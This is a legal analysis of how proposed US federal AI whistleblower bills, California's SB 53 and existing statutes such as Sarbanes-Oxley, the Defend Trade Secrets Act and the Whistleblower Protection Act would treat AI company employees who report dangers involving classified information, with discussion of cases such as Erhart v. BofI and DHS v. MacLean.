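The bill protects an employee's report to anyone with supervisory authority over her, whether or not that person has a clearance. If her supervisor has no clearance, she may describe what she saw in the company's own tests but not the agency's classified finding. An employee who reads the bill without a lawyer could easily conclude, wrongly, that she can safely tell her supervisor anything.

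Disclosure to regulators is less straightforward, because the bill doesn't define the "appropriate regulatory official" and no federal agency regulates AI as such. Many staff at a consumer or labour regulator will have no clearance. FBI agents have clearance, but they must also have a need to know. The officials most clearly entitled to hear about a classified test are usually those at the agency that ran it. If that agency is the NSA, she could lawfully tell its cleared officials that her company is ignoring their finding, but the company might then be free to fire her for it, because the NSA is neither a regulator nor, in the ordinary sense, a law enforcement agency.

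The list also omits inspectors general. Many of their offices employ criminal investigators, so a whistleblower could argue that such an office is a law enforcement agency, and she might well win. Still, it is odd to leave this open to argument, because inspectors general are among the main officials designated by other laws to receive complaints involving classified information.

The bill protects a report to "any" Member of Congress, including one who sits on no committee that handles secrets. Members don't hold security clearances. By long practice they receive classified information because of their office, although the executive branch maintains that they must also need to know it. Their aides do need clearances. Congress and the executive branch have long disputed whether a whistleblower may lawfully give a Member classified information without her agency's permission, and the bill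 does not resolve the question. In practice, an email containing classified information would reach an aide first, over an unclassified system, and would break the handling rules even if the Member were entitled to the content.

### Claims that depend on classified evidence

Pursuing her claim could spread the secret further. Under the aviation procedure, the Labor Department notifies the company of her allegations and the substance of her evidence. The bill extends this notice to every person she names in the complaint. If she includes the classified finding, she discloses it to the department's staff and, through them, to managers and lawyers who may have no clearance. She may struggle to show why her fear was reasonable if she leaves it out.

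Classified evidence also complicates a lawsuit under the bill. Congress has set procedures for handling it in criminal trials, but they do not apply to civil ones. The government can intervene and assert the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence whose release would endanger national security, and judges have dismissed some cases that could not go on without such evidence. The bill does not provide for sealed proceedings, a cleared judge or a way for the employee's lawyer to get a clearance. These gaps would rarely affect an employee whose warning rests on unclassified tests.

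### The other federal texts

On 27 April 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced the *American Leadership in AI Act* (H.R. 8516), a larger package that includes nearly the same protections. Its whistleblower part has the same definitions, recipients and remedies, and uses the same phrase, "any lawful act".

Less than six weeks later, Obernolte, now working with Representative Lori Trahan, released a discussion draft with narrower protection. Section 113 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) keeps the same recipients for reports and the same remedies but changes what an employee may report.

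| Subject of the report | S. 1792 and H.R. 8516 | Section 113 of the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse that could let someone steal an advanced AI system | Covered | Only if it breaks federal law |
| Breach of federal law connected with AI | Covered | Covered |
| Poor response to a serious but legal danger | Covered | Not in the definition of "AI violation" |
| Disclosures that civil service law protects | Not mentioned | Covered, if lawful |
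| Classified information | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The narrowing matters less than it seems for the largest companies, because another section of the draft would require them to write a safety framework and comply with it. A large developer that released a model in breach of its own risk thresholds would then be breaking federal law, and an employee could report that. This would not help an employee whose company's framework overlooked the danger, or whose company was too small to need a framework.

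The reference to civil service law may restore some of what the new definition removes, because that law protects federal employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It would also import that law's restrictions on secret information, so the draft may contain a content exclusion that does not appear in section 113 itself. It is unclear how a court would apply rules for federal employees to a private company. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, which a company would surely quote in court, does not mention the reference and describes section 113 as protecting people who lawfully report a violation of federal AI law.

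In July Obernolte introduced the safety rules as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The official summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, describes nine sections, none about whistleblowers. The omission is strange because the bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and the company's own staff would often be the first to know of such a risk. The bill would direct the department to set up a secure way for auditors to submit reports, but the summary describes no equivalent for employees.

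The same bill shows that drafters can also overlook secrecy in provisions that don't involve employees. It would let companies redact their published safety reports to protect national security, but would give licensed auditors access to "unredacted materials" at any time. The summary mentions no clearance requirement for those auditors. An auditor without a clearance could not lawfully read a classified NSA assessment, even if the bill gave her a right to inspect it.

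### Where the bills stand

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered protections nearly identical to those in S. 1792 as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, according to Sayidali and colleagues. They say the amendment extends protection to contractors, but S. 1792 already covered independent contractors. If the two texts are as close as they report, the amendment has the same lawful-act condition. They mention no new wording on classified information or criminal law.

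The defence bill would be a sensible place for such wording, because the committees that write it deal with classified programmes every year. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of Congress were still pressing that month to add chip export controls to the bill. At the start of December, it was still unclear whether the whistleblower amendment would survive.

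In late September, Grassley also tried to pass S. 1792 more quickly by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on 5 November. Legal 500 names no objector and gives no reason for the failure, so its account does not show whether secrecy was an issue.

The House package has moved a little further. Its sponsors split the June draft into separate bills, and 11 of them cleared the House Science Committee in July, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). None had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act was with a different committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. He thought a combined bill could be ready for a vote in December.

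Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers. S. 1792 has three Democratic sponsors, so its prospects do not depend on Grassley's party keeping the Senate. Reintroduction would also be the easiest time to add a sentence on classified information.

### The AIWI and CARMA proposals

The most detailed published suggestions for amending the bill come from two nonprofits that want it to pass: the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports people inside AI companies who raise concerns, and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank. Their joint analysis, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), appeared in July.

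They propose protecting some disclosures to the public, which S. 1792 does not cover. An employee could go public if she had already reported the problem and nobody had taken adequate action within a reasonable time. She could also go public immediately if she reasonably believed that the danger was imminent and serious, or that reporting through official channels would be futile or would lead to retaliation or concealment of evidence. Disclosures "involving classified information" would not be protected.

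That exclusion is reasonable in principle. Someone who publishes a secret cannot control who reads it, and even a well-founded fear of imminent danger does not mean that every reader is cleared to see it. But the wording needs work, because an interview about a model might "involve" classified information if one answer in twenty repeats a classified figure, or merely because a classified assessment of the same model exists. A drafter could avoid this problem by excluding only the classified part.

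The exclusion could also unintentionally affect the rest of the statute. Courts often assume that when Congress includes a limit in one clause and omits it from another, it did so deliberately. If only the clause on public disclosure mentioned classified information, an employee could argue that Congress had chosen not to exclude such information from reports to supervisors or regulators. The company would probably win by answering that "any lawful act" still governs every report, but it would be better to avoid the dispute. The "any lawful act" condition would also have to deal with Restricted Data and export-controlled technology, because the proposed exclusion mentions neither.

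Gitau and colleagues make several other proposals that affect secrecy less directly. One would delete the phrase about a company's "failure to appropriately respond", so that an employee could report a serious danger however the company had handled it. They argue that the phrase has no precedent in federal whistleblower law and gives employers a built-in defence. That defence would be especially strong where the government is involved. A company could say that it had told the NSA, that it was following the agency's advice and that the details were classified. The employee could not show that the company's response to the danger was inadequate, and might not be allowed to learn what it was.

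Another suggested amendment to S. 1792 would protect an employee who refuses an order she reasonably believes would break federal law. The bill now protects reports and help with investigations, but not refusals. If a manager told her to paste a classified assessment into the company's chat tool and she declined, the bill would not protect her unless she also reported him. Because the amendment would protect people who keep secrets properly, even officials who dislike whistleblowers should have little reason to oppose it.

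Another proposal would extend the bill to outsiders who have access to a company's non-public systems under a written agreement. Independent testers often work for organisations that the AI company does not pay, so the current text does not cover them. Since agencies may share classified assessments with researchers too, some of these testers could face the same choice as the engineer, but with less protection.

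The two groups would also forbid employers to impede protected reports, following a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The rights in S. 1792 cannot be signed away, but the bill does not punish a company for writing an agreement that scares people into silence. Under the proposed rule, a company that ordered staff never to discuss government assessments with Congress would risk a violation, because the order would cover lawful conversations as well as unlawful ones. The company would have to tell staff which reports they could still make. Most of the remaining proposals concern money and deterrence, such as fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation and a presumption that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation.

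### California's SB 53

Congress is still debating its bills, but California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is already law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations.

SB 53's whistleblower provisions cover fewer people than the federal bills. They protect only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and injuring someone. An engineer who runs dangerous-capability tests qualifies, but one who trains models and happens to see an alarming result may not. Contractors are not covered. People outside the group can rely on California's general whistleblower statute, but it protects reports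 of illegal conduct and makes an exception for employers who discipline staff for breaching the confidentiality of trade secrets.

Under SB 53, a covered employee may report that her company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a "catastrophic risk". Such a risk exists when a model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Sayidali and colleagues rightly call this much narrower than the federal standard. The employee may also report any breach of the law's transparency rules, however small the danger.

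The definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal government activity. The clause on catastrophic risk therefore does not protect an employee on a classified military project who thinks the planned use of a model is legal but reckless.

Under SB 53, a covered employee may report to the state attorney general, "a federal authority", a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include the state legislature or the press, and it does not name Congress. But "a federal authority" is broader than the regulators and law enforcement agencies in S. 1792, and easily includes the NSA or an inspector general. On this point, SB 53 suits an employee with classified evidence better than S. 1792 does.

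SB 53 addresses national security mainly in its rules for companies. A developer that publishes a safety framework or a report on a model may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and must keep the unredacted text for five years. These redactions can make a whistleblower's work harder. If an engineer suspects that her company invoked national security to hide an embarrassing test, the proof may be in the classified assessment the company cites.

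SB 53's whistleblower provisions contain no exception for secrets and do not use the word "lawful". Read literally, they bar a company from punishing a covered employee for giving the state attorney general a classified document, and from having a policy that prevents her from doing so. A company with a classified federal contract must have such a policy. Under SB 53's closing provisions, the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract or where federal law preempts it, but the whistleblower provisions do not mention these limits.

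### Why a state cannot open federal secrets to its attorney general

Even without those closing provisions, California could not make the disclosure lawful. Under the Constitution, federal law prevails over conflicting state law, so a state's permission is no defence to a federal crime. The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), holding that Congress could ban marijuana even for patients whose medical use California allowed. California's permission would not protect someone charged under the Espionage Act with giving a defence secret to a state official.

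The federal government decides who may receive its classified information. State officials can obtain clearances through a federal programme, so an attorney general might have one. Even then, enforcing California's AI law is unlikely to count as a need to know unless a federal agency agrees. SB 53 also lets employees use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline, but the hotline is unsuitable for classified findings even if the person who reads the message is cleared.

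It is less clear whether the state could at least protect her job. A California court might reason that the state was only regulating employers, not authorising a leak. The company would reply that an order to reinstate someone who had disclosed federal secrets would obstruct federal law, and that SB 53 itself does not apply in that case. The company's argument looks stronger, particularly if the government has told it to remove her from classified work. No court appears to have decided the question.

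She can still tell the attorney general what she saw in the company's own tests and why it frightened her. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law and allows the attorney general to pass them to the federal government, but the office must first strongly consider risks to national security. A federal official with the right clearance could then look up the classified assessment without her having disclosed it. She would still have to be careful, because the existence of an assessment, or the fact that a particular agency carried it out, may itself be classified.

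New York's legislature dealt with state access more directly. Its RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, would have let the attorney general see a developer's full safety protocol on request, "with redactions only to the extent required by federal law". Later amendments moved the act closer to SB 53. The earlier wording is still a good model for rules on state access to documents, since it gives the state everything except what federal law withholds. But it covered only what companies must hand over and did not protect employees.

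Congress may override parts of these laws. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as the Act's targets. SB 53's protection for employees who report a catastrophic danger does not clearly fall into any of those categories, so it might survive. SB 53 also protects employees who report violations of its transparency rules, but that protection would have little effect if the Act overrode those rules.

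The June draft goes further and would bar, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It exempts laws of general applicability, but SB 53's whistleblower provisions apply only to frontier developers, so a company would argue that they are barred along with the rest of the law. A California safety tester who reported a grave danger that involved no violation of federal law could then lose her state protection and not be covered by section 113's definition of an AI violation.

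## Sarbanes-Oxley and the Defend Trade Secrets Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. The Act protects "any lawful act" of reporting, the phrase now used in the AI bills. Courts and Labor Department judges have since often had to decide what an employee may do with her company's secrets, but no known decision applies the phrase to classified information.

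The Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers companies whose securities are registered with the SEC or that must file reports with it, along with their subsidiaries and contractors. An engineer at a privately held AI company may therefore have no claim, although the Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) that the Act can protect employees of a public company's private contractors. OSHA, the Labor Department agency that receives complaints under the Act, publishes the text in *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*.

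To be protected under Sarbanes-Oxley, an employee must reasonably believe that she is reporting mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of an SEC rule, or a breach of federal law on fraud against shareholders. She may report to a federal regulatory or law enforcement agency, a Member or committee of Congress, or a supervisor or colleague with authority to investigate. If her company punishes her, she has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department.

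### Two Boeing auditors and a reporter

Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann audited the computer controls behind Boeing's financial reporting. In 2007 they complained to managers that outside contractors were both designing and auditing the controls, and that unauthorised people could change audit results in the software that held them. A reporter from the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer* contacted both men. Neumann eventually spoke to her and sent her the text of a manager's email reminding staff not to release information to the media. Tides forwarded work emails and internal documents to her. After the newspaper published the article, Boeing investigated both men and fired them for releasing company information.

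The auditors argued that the Act protected their disclosures to the press because a newspaper story may "cause information to be provided" to Congress or regulators. The federal appeals court for the western states rejected this argument. In *Nicholas Tides, et al v. The Boeing Company*, Silverman (2011) wrote for the court that the auditors' reading would protect almost any disclosure to anyone, making the Act's list of recipients meaningless. Congress could have added the media to the list or protected "any disclosure", as it had for federal employees. The court did not decide whether a separate clause, on assisting legal proceedings, might sometimes cover disclosures to the press.

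Tides and Neumann lost because Sarbanes-Oxley does not include newspapers among the recipients of protected disclosures. The court did not consider whether the leaks were lawful, and nobody accused either employee of a crime. S. 1792 also omits the press from its list of recipients.

### Employees who took documents

Documents make a report to a regulator more persuasive, and employees often take them without permission. The case of Matthew Vannoy, who ran the corporate credit card programme at the chemical company Celanese, raised the question of whether taking them is still a "lawful act".

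Vannoy believed Celanese employees were charging millions of dollars to company cards without proper records, making the company's accounts and tax returns wrong. In 2007 he applied for a reward from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and sent it 33 documents containing confidential company information. Celanese then found that he had also emailed a file with 1,600 social security numbers to an account in his partner's name, suspended him without pay, and later fired him. A Labor Department judge dismissed his complaint, partly because he had taken the data in breach of company policy.

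The U.S. Department of Labor's Administrative Review Board reversed that decision in its *Final Decision and Order of Remand* (2011). The board held that the IRS could count as a "federal regulatory agency" because the Act does not limit reports to the SEC. It also quoted a Senate report's statement that the Act protects employees who "take lawful acts to disclose information". The board observed that Vannoy might have broken company policy, but that the local police had investigated and nobody had charged him. It ordered a hearing on whether the way he transferred the data was protected.

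In 2013 the judge who had first ruled against Vannoy found for him. He concluded that Vannoy had removed the data solely to support his complaints, according to *SOX Gone Wild* by Orrick, a law firm that represents employers. He awarded Vannoy about $271,000 in back pay, $84,000 for future lost pay and $25,000 for distress. *Judge*, by The Employment Law Group, which represents employees, reports that he also found that Vannoy's supervisor had fabricated the incident that supposedly led to the dismissal. The company's bad behaviour helped Vannoy, so an employee who took the same files from a more honest employer might not do as well.

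An earlier federal case reached the opposite result. Robert Jennings was the senior tax executive at JDS Uniphase, a technology company that fired him for hiring a temporary worker without the required checks. He kept confidential documents afterwards, including business plans and emails with lawyers, and the company sued him for breaking his confidentiality agreement. Jennings argued that he needed the documents for his whistleblower claim and that enforcing the agreement would conflict with California's policy of encouraging whistleblowers.

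Judge T. S. Ellis, who had also decided the lobbyists' case on spoken leaks, wrote in *JDS Uniphase Corp. v. Jennings* (2007) that "Sarbanes-Oxley is not a license to steal documents and break contracts." Jennings could have told his lawyer what he knew and obtained the documents by subpoena. Ellis accepted that an employee might be justified in copying documents if she could show that the company would otherwise destroy them, but Jennings had not alleged this. The ruling concerned a contract, and Ellis did not interpret the words "lawful act".

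Fear that evidence would be destroyed mattered more in a case about BofI, an internet bank in San Diego. Charles Erhart, a junior internal auditor, thought the bank was misleading its regulators. After his supervisor suddenly resigned in March 2015, Erhart feared that the bank would destroy the evidence. He gave documents to the bank's main regulator, copied others to a USB drive and emailed his mother a spreadsheet of customers' social security numbers for safekeeping. He also opened some files on his girlfriend's computer. He sued the bank for retaliation, and the bank countersued, according to *Erhart v BofI* (2017), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California.

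The bank asked the judge to throw out Erhart's whistleblower defences before trial. She let the main defences go forward, even those covering the copies he gave to his mother and girlfriend. According to Orrick's *Whistleblower’s Ability to Breach Confidentiality Agreement* (2017), she considered whether he feared that the information would be destroyed and whether he forwarded it to support his allegations. Erhart had to prove that his actions were reasonable. Proskauer, another law firm that represents employers, read the decision as allowing limited self-help "to the extent necessary" to support the allegations.

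In 2022 a jury awarded Erhart $1.5 million, a third of it for defamation, and rejected the bank's six remaining claims, including breach of contract and computer fraud. The judge refused to order a new trial (Bashant, 2023, *Erhart v. Bofi Holding Inc*), by which point the case had taken Erhart eight years.

### Why these cases do not settle the classified question

Vannoy's and Erhart's cases suggest that an employee does not lose protection merely by breaking a company policy or confidentiality agreement, but they do not define "lawful". The law firm Seyfarth pointed out that the board in Vannoy's case mentioned the lack of charges but did not otherwise explain the term. The lack of charges is a poor test of whether an act was lawful, because prosecutors decline cases for many reasons. In a leak case, they may decline because a trial would reveal more secrets.

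The U.S. Department of Labor's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) Whistleblower Digest* (2011) collects rulings on the confidentiality of material such as salary data, marketing plans and lawyers' advice. Judges can protect this material by sealing documents or limiting who sees them, because disclosure would do little harm to anyone but the company.

The reasoning in the document cases would be hard to extend to classified information. A judge can balance a company's interest in confidentiality against the public's interest in exposing fraud. Congress has favored disclosure, as the board noted in Vannoy's case, by paying rewards to people who bring agencies non-public information. But the interest in keeping a classified document secret is the government's, and the government may not be a party to the case. The Espionage Act also has no exception for someone who took only what she needed. Fear that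 the documents would be destroyed would not help much either, since taking a classified document home for safekeeping can be a crime. A judge would probably have to find the engineer's act unlawful, even if the judge admired her motives.

### Immunity from trade secret claims

Unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives whistleblowers immunity under trade secret law if they meet its conditions. The idea came from Leahy and Grassley's amendment, *Immunity from Liability for Confidential Disclosure of a Trade Secret*. Grassley is also the lead sponsor of the AI whistleblower bill, which has no equivalent immunity.

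Under section 1833(b), in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage*, an individual is not criminally or civilly liable under any federal or state trade secret law for a disclosure that she makes:

- in confidence;
- to a federal, state or local government official, "directly or indirectly", or to an attorney; and
- solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

These conditions allow the engineer to disclose the secret to a wide range of officials and lawyers. The official's agency need not have any power over the suspected violation, although a narrower exception in the same section required this until 2016. The lawyer need not represent the engineer. The suspected violation can be of any law, whereas Sarbanes-Oxley covers only the frauds and securities violations it lists.

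The word "solely" is stricter, because a company could argue that an engineer loses her immunity if she sends test results to an official partly to warn him and partly to impress him before a job interview. The phrase "in confidence" excludes a public comment on an agency's website, even though officials will read it.

She may also include a trade secret in a court filing made under seal. If she sues for retaliation after reporting a suspected violation, she may give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case, as long as she files any document containing it under seal and otherwise discloses it only under a court order.

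A company can still sue an employee whom the immunity protects. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. A federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the trade secret claim because it was not yet clear what the documents contained or how the employee would use them. An employee may therefore have to pay a lawyer to prove that the immunity applies.

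The Defend Trade Secrets Act's immunity covers only trade secret law. BofI sued Erhart for breach of contract, conversion (taking someone else's property), disloyalty, negligence and breaches of computer crime laws. None of these was a trade secret claim, so the immunity, on its plain wording, would not have defeated any of them. The Act also does not protect an employee's job.

### The notice requirement

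Employers must mention the immunity in any agreement they signed or updated with an employee after 11 May 2016 if it covers trade secrets or other confidential information. They can instead refer to a policy document that explains how to report suspected violations. Employees here include contractors and consultants.

The penalty for leaving out the notice is mild. If the company later sues an employee it failed to notify under the federal trade secret law, it cannot recover exemplary damages (extra damages meant to punish) or its lawyers' fees, but it can still recover its actual losses. The employee has the immunity even without the notice, but if she has never heard of it, she may be too frightened to make the disclosure it protects.

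At a company that handles classified information, even a correct notice under the Defend Trade Secrets Act could mislead an employee. She would read that she may give confidential information to "an attorney". That is true of the company's trade secrets, but her lawyer probably has no security clearance, and giving him a classified page could be a crime. Companies could easily add a sentence about this, though the Act does not require it.

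### The savings clause

The section ends with a savings clause. Except where the section expressly provides otherwise, it does not permit any act "otherwise prohibited by law" or reduce anyone's liability for one. The clause gives the example of getting hold of material unlawfully, by unauthorised means.

The opening exception is necessary because trade secret law prohibits many of the disclosures that the section is meant to allow. Without it, a company could argue that the savings clause cancelled the immunity. With it, the immunity stands and every other law still applies. An engineer who uses a colleague's password to open a restricted folder, then confidentially sends the contents to an official to report a crime, should be immune from trade secret liability for sending them. Prosecutors could still charge her for entering the folder.

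A lawful-act condition could treat her more harshly, because she would lose her protection altogether if a judge regarded opening the folder and sending the file as one act. Under the savings clause, she remains liable for what she did wrong and keeps her immunity for the rest. This is fairer and also easier to apply, because a judge can decide the trade secret claim without first deciding whether she committed some other crime.

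The clause does not mention classified information, but the immunity does not protect anyone from liability under the Espionage Act, the export laws or the rules on Restricted Data, because acts that violate them are prohibited "by law".

### An engineer sends test results to a federal agency

Suppose the engineer's company is publicly traded and has assured investors that its new model cannot help unskilled people break into bank networks. Eleven pages of internal test results show that it can. She downloads them from a folder her team uses and emails them to an official at the SEC, asking him to keep them confidential.

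Both laws should protect her. The results are probably trade secrets, but she disclosed them in confidence to a federal official solely to report what she suspects is securities fraud, so the company has no valid trade secret claim against her and prosecutors cannot charge her with trade secret theft. Sarbanes-Oxley forbids the company to fire her for the report, because the SEC is a federal regulatory agency and she reasonably believes that the company misled its investors. The company might point to her confidentiality agreement, but she is in a better position than Vannoy or Erhart because she took only what she needed and sent it only to a regulator.

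If she sent the same pages to the Commerce Department's AI testing centre instead, the trade secret immunity would still apply, because the recipient would be a federal official. But the centre tests models and does not regulate them, so Sarbanes-Oxley might not protect her job.

#### The danger breaks no law

Now suppose the company had told investors plainly what the model could do, and that no law forbids releasing it. The engineer still thinks the release is reckless and emails the same pages to the same official.

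Sarbanes-Oxley no longer helps the engineer, because she is not reporting fraud or a breach of securities law. To be protected, she must actually believe that the company is breaking one of the listed laws, and here she believes only that it is doing something dangerous. She would not need to be right about the law, but her belief would have to be reasonable. According to Proskauer's *CA District Court Upholds $1.5 Million Jury Verdict*, the judge in Erhart's case measured the reasonableness of his belief against his limited experience as a junior auditor and refused to hold him to a lawyer's standard.

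She loses the trade secret immunity too, because she doesn't suspect a violation of any law. Prosecutors would still struggle to charge her with trade secret theft, since she has no economic motive, but the company could sue her. (If she suspected that the company had broken California's transparency rules for AI developers, she would be immune again.)

S. 1792 would fill only half of this gap. Its protection for reports of a "substantial and specific danger" could save her job if the SEC counts as an appropriate recipient, but it would not give her immunity from a trade secret claim. She could argue that the lawsuit was retaliation, and might well win. Congress could make that argument unnecessary by extending the immunity to every report the bill protects.

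#### One page is classified

A variation on the original case, in which the company misled its investors, adds a twelfth page that summarises a classified government assessment of the model. The SEC official has no clearance.

Sending that page may well be a crime under the Espionage Act, and the trade secret immunity does not change this. The immunity should still cover the other eleven pages, since it applies to disclosing trade secrets and her reason for disclosing them has not changed. Asking the official to keep everything confidential does not help with the twelfth page, because a promise of confidentiality does not replace a clearance. For the same reason, she could not safely put the page in a sealed court filing, which the court staff and company lawyers handling the case could still read.

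Under Sarbanes-Oxley, as under S. 1792, it is unclear whether one unlawful page would make the whole email unlawful. She could cite Erhart's case to argue that it would not. The judge in that case considered his disclosures to regulators, family and the press separately, according to Littler's *Trade Secrets and Whistleblower Disclosures*. But Erhart made those disclosures to different people at different times, so a court would have to go further than that judge did to split a single email into lawful and unlawful parts.

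Even if she won that argument, the company could say it would have fired her for the twelfth page alone. Celanese and BofI both failed to prove they would have fired their employees anyway, and their conduct made them hard to believe. A company that has promised the government that it will guard classified information would find it much easier to persuade a jury.

Her position would be far stronger if she sent only the eleven pages and told the official only what they showed. If she thought the classified page was essential, she could send it separately, over a secure system, to an FBI agent who was cleared and needed it to investigate the fraud. The FBI is a law enforcement agency, so Sarbanes-Oxley should protect that disclosure too.

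## The Whistleblower Protection Act and the air marshal case

The Whistleblower Protection Act protects "any disclosure" of wrongdoing by a federal employee and does not limit the audience, so an employee who goes to a newspaper can sometimes keep her job, unlike Boeing's auditors. The law is named after a 1989 statute that strengthened rules from 1978. Its central provision, section 2302(b)(8) of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, sets different conditions for disclosing secret information depending on who receives it.

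The Act covers the government's own AI testers but not the staff of private AI companies. It still matters to those companies because a draft AI bill in the House of Representatives borrows from it.

### What a federal employee may tell whom

An agency may not take or threaten a "personnel action" against an employee because of a protected disclosure. Personnel actions include firing an employee, denying her a promotion, ordering a psychiatric examination and enforcing a nondisclosure agreement. For her disclosure to be protected, the employee must reasonably believe that her information is evidence of a violation of a law, rule or regulation, gross mismanagement, gross waste of public money, abuse of authority, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Her belief is reasonable if a disinterested observer who knew the same essential facts could share it, and her motive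 is irrelevant.

The conditions then depend on the recipient:

| Recipient | Unclassified information | Classified information |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, including a reporter | Protected, unless the disclosure is "specifically prohibited by law" or an executive order requires secrecy | Not protected |
| The Special Counsel, an inspector general, or an employee whom the agency head has designated | Protected | Protected |
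| Congress | Protected | Protected only if the head of a non-intelligence agency classified it and it does not reveal intelligence sources and methods |

The Whistleblower Protection Act excludes some public disclosures because of their content. An employee loses protection if a law specifically prohibits the disclosure, or if the information is "specifically required by Executive order to be kept secret" for national defence or foreign affairs. She might argue that no order requires secrecy for information that officials classified only to hide a crime, since the executive order on classification forbids this. But if a court disagreed, she could lose her job and perhaps her liberty.

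Neither exclusion applies if an employee goes to an inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that investigates retaliation against federal employees. For example, a tester at the Commerce Department's AI centre who believes that her superiors are ignoring a classified finding can take it to the department's inspector general without losing her protection. But the Act does not give her immunity, so she still needs a cleared recipient and a secure way to deliver the finding. The head of her agency must ensure that employees know how to make "a lawful disclosure" of classified information to these officials, and she would be wise to ask for those instructions first.

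In 2019, Congress added the provision on disclosures to Congress. It may protect the tester when she gives the finding to a congressional committee if the Secretary of Commerce classified it, but not if the NSA did, because the NSA belongs to the intelligence community. The provision refers to information classified "by the head of an agency", but subordinates with delegated authority make many classification decisions. A court would probably treat their decisions as the head's, but an agency could argue otherwise.

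The same subsection ends by providing that nothing in it authorises punishing an employee who "discloses information to Congress", whether or not the information is classified. This protection is weaker for the tester than it seems, because an agency that disciplines her for giving the NSA's finding to a committee can claim that its authority comes from other laws.

The Act leaves out the FBI and the main intelligence agencies, whose employees have separate rules. It also excludes some policy-making positions.

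#### Suppressed research

A 2012 provision, which the U.S. Code prints as a note to section 2302, could be especially useful to government AI testers. It covers evidence of "censorship related to research, analysis, or technical information", including any effort to suppress such work. The employee must reasonably believe that the censorship is causing or will cause a harm the main provision covers, such as a violation of law or a specific danger to public safety.

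White House officials told the Commerce centre in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments. A tester who merely disagreed with that decision would have no protection for criticising it in public. But if she reasonably believed an unpublished assessment showed an imminent danger to hospitals, she could have a claim even if she told a reporter about it, as long as no executive order required secrecy and no statute specifically prohibited the disclosure.

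### Robert MacLean and the cancelled flights

The leading case on "specifically prohibited by law" is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015). Robert MacLean became an air marshal in 2001, guarding passenger flights for the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). In July 2003 the Department of Homeland Security warned that al Qaeda was plotting to hijack airliners and that at least one attack could come by the end of the summer. The TSA called in every air marshal for a briefing, where an official told MacLean that the hijackers planned to smuggle weapons in camera equipment or children's toys, overpower the crew or marshals, and fly the planes into targets on the East Coast.

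A few days later, the TSA sent MacLean a text message cancelling all overnight missions from Las Vegas, where he was based, until early August. He thought this was dangerous, and also illegal because federal law required marshals on flights with high security risks and gave priority to long nonstop flights. A supervisor told him the agency wanted to save money on hotels. He then called the office of the department's inspector general, where an agent told him nothing could be done.

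MacLean told an MSNBC reporter about the cancellations. After the story appeared, several Members of Congress criticised the TSA, and the agency put the marshals back on the flights within 24 hours. The TSA did not know who had talked to the reporter. In 2004, MacLean appeared in disguise on NBC to complain that the marshals' dress code made them easy to spot, and colleagues recognised his voice. During the investigation that followed, he admitted to the earlier disclosure, and the TSA fired him for it in April 2006.

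The cancellations were unclassified but fell under "sensitive security information", a category the TSA had created by regulation to share security details with people who have no clearance, such as airport staff. A 2002 statute required the TSA to "prescribe regulations prohibiting the disclosure" of information if the agency's head decided that disclosure would harm transport security. The regulations listed 18 types of information, including details of air marshals' missions. MacLean did not dispute before the Supreme Court that he had broken the regulations.

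The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, ruled that a law had specifically prohibited the air marshal's disclosure. A federal appeals court disagreed, and the government took the case to the Supreme Court.

### Why a regulation was not enough

The government first argued that the TSA's regulations were "law". Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for seven of the nine justices, rejected this mainly because of the wording around the exclusion. Congress had used the phrase "law, rule, or regulation" nine times in section 2302, including earlier in the sentence that contains the exclusion, so it presumably meant something narrower when it wrote only "law".

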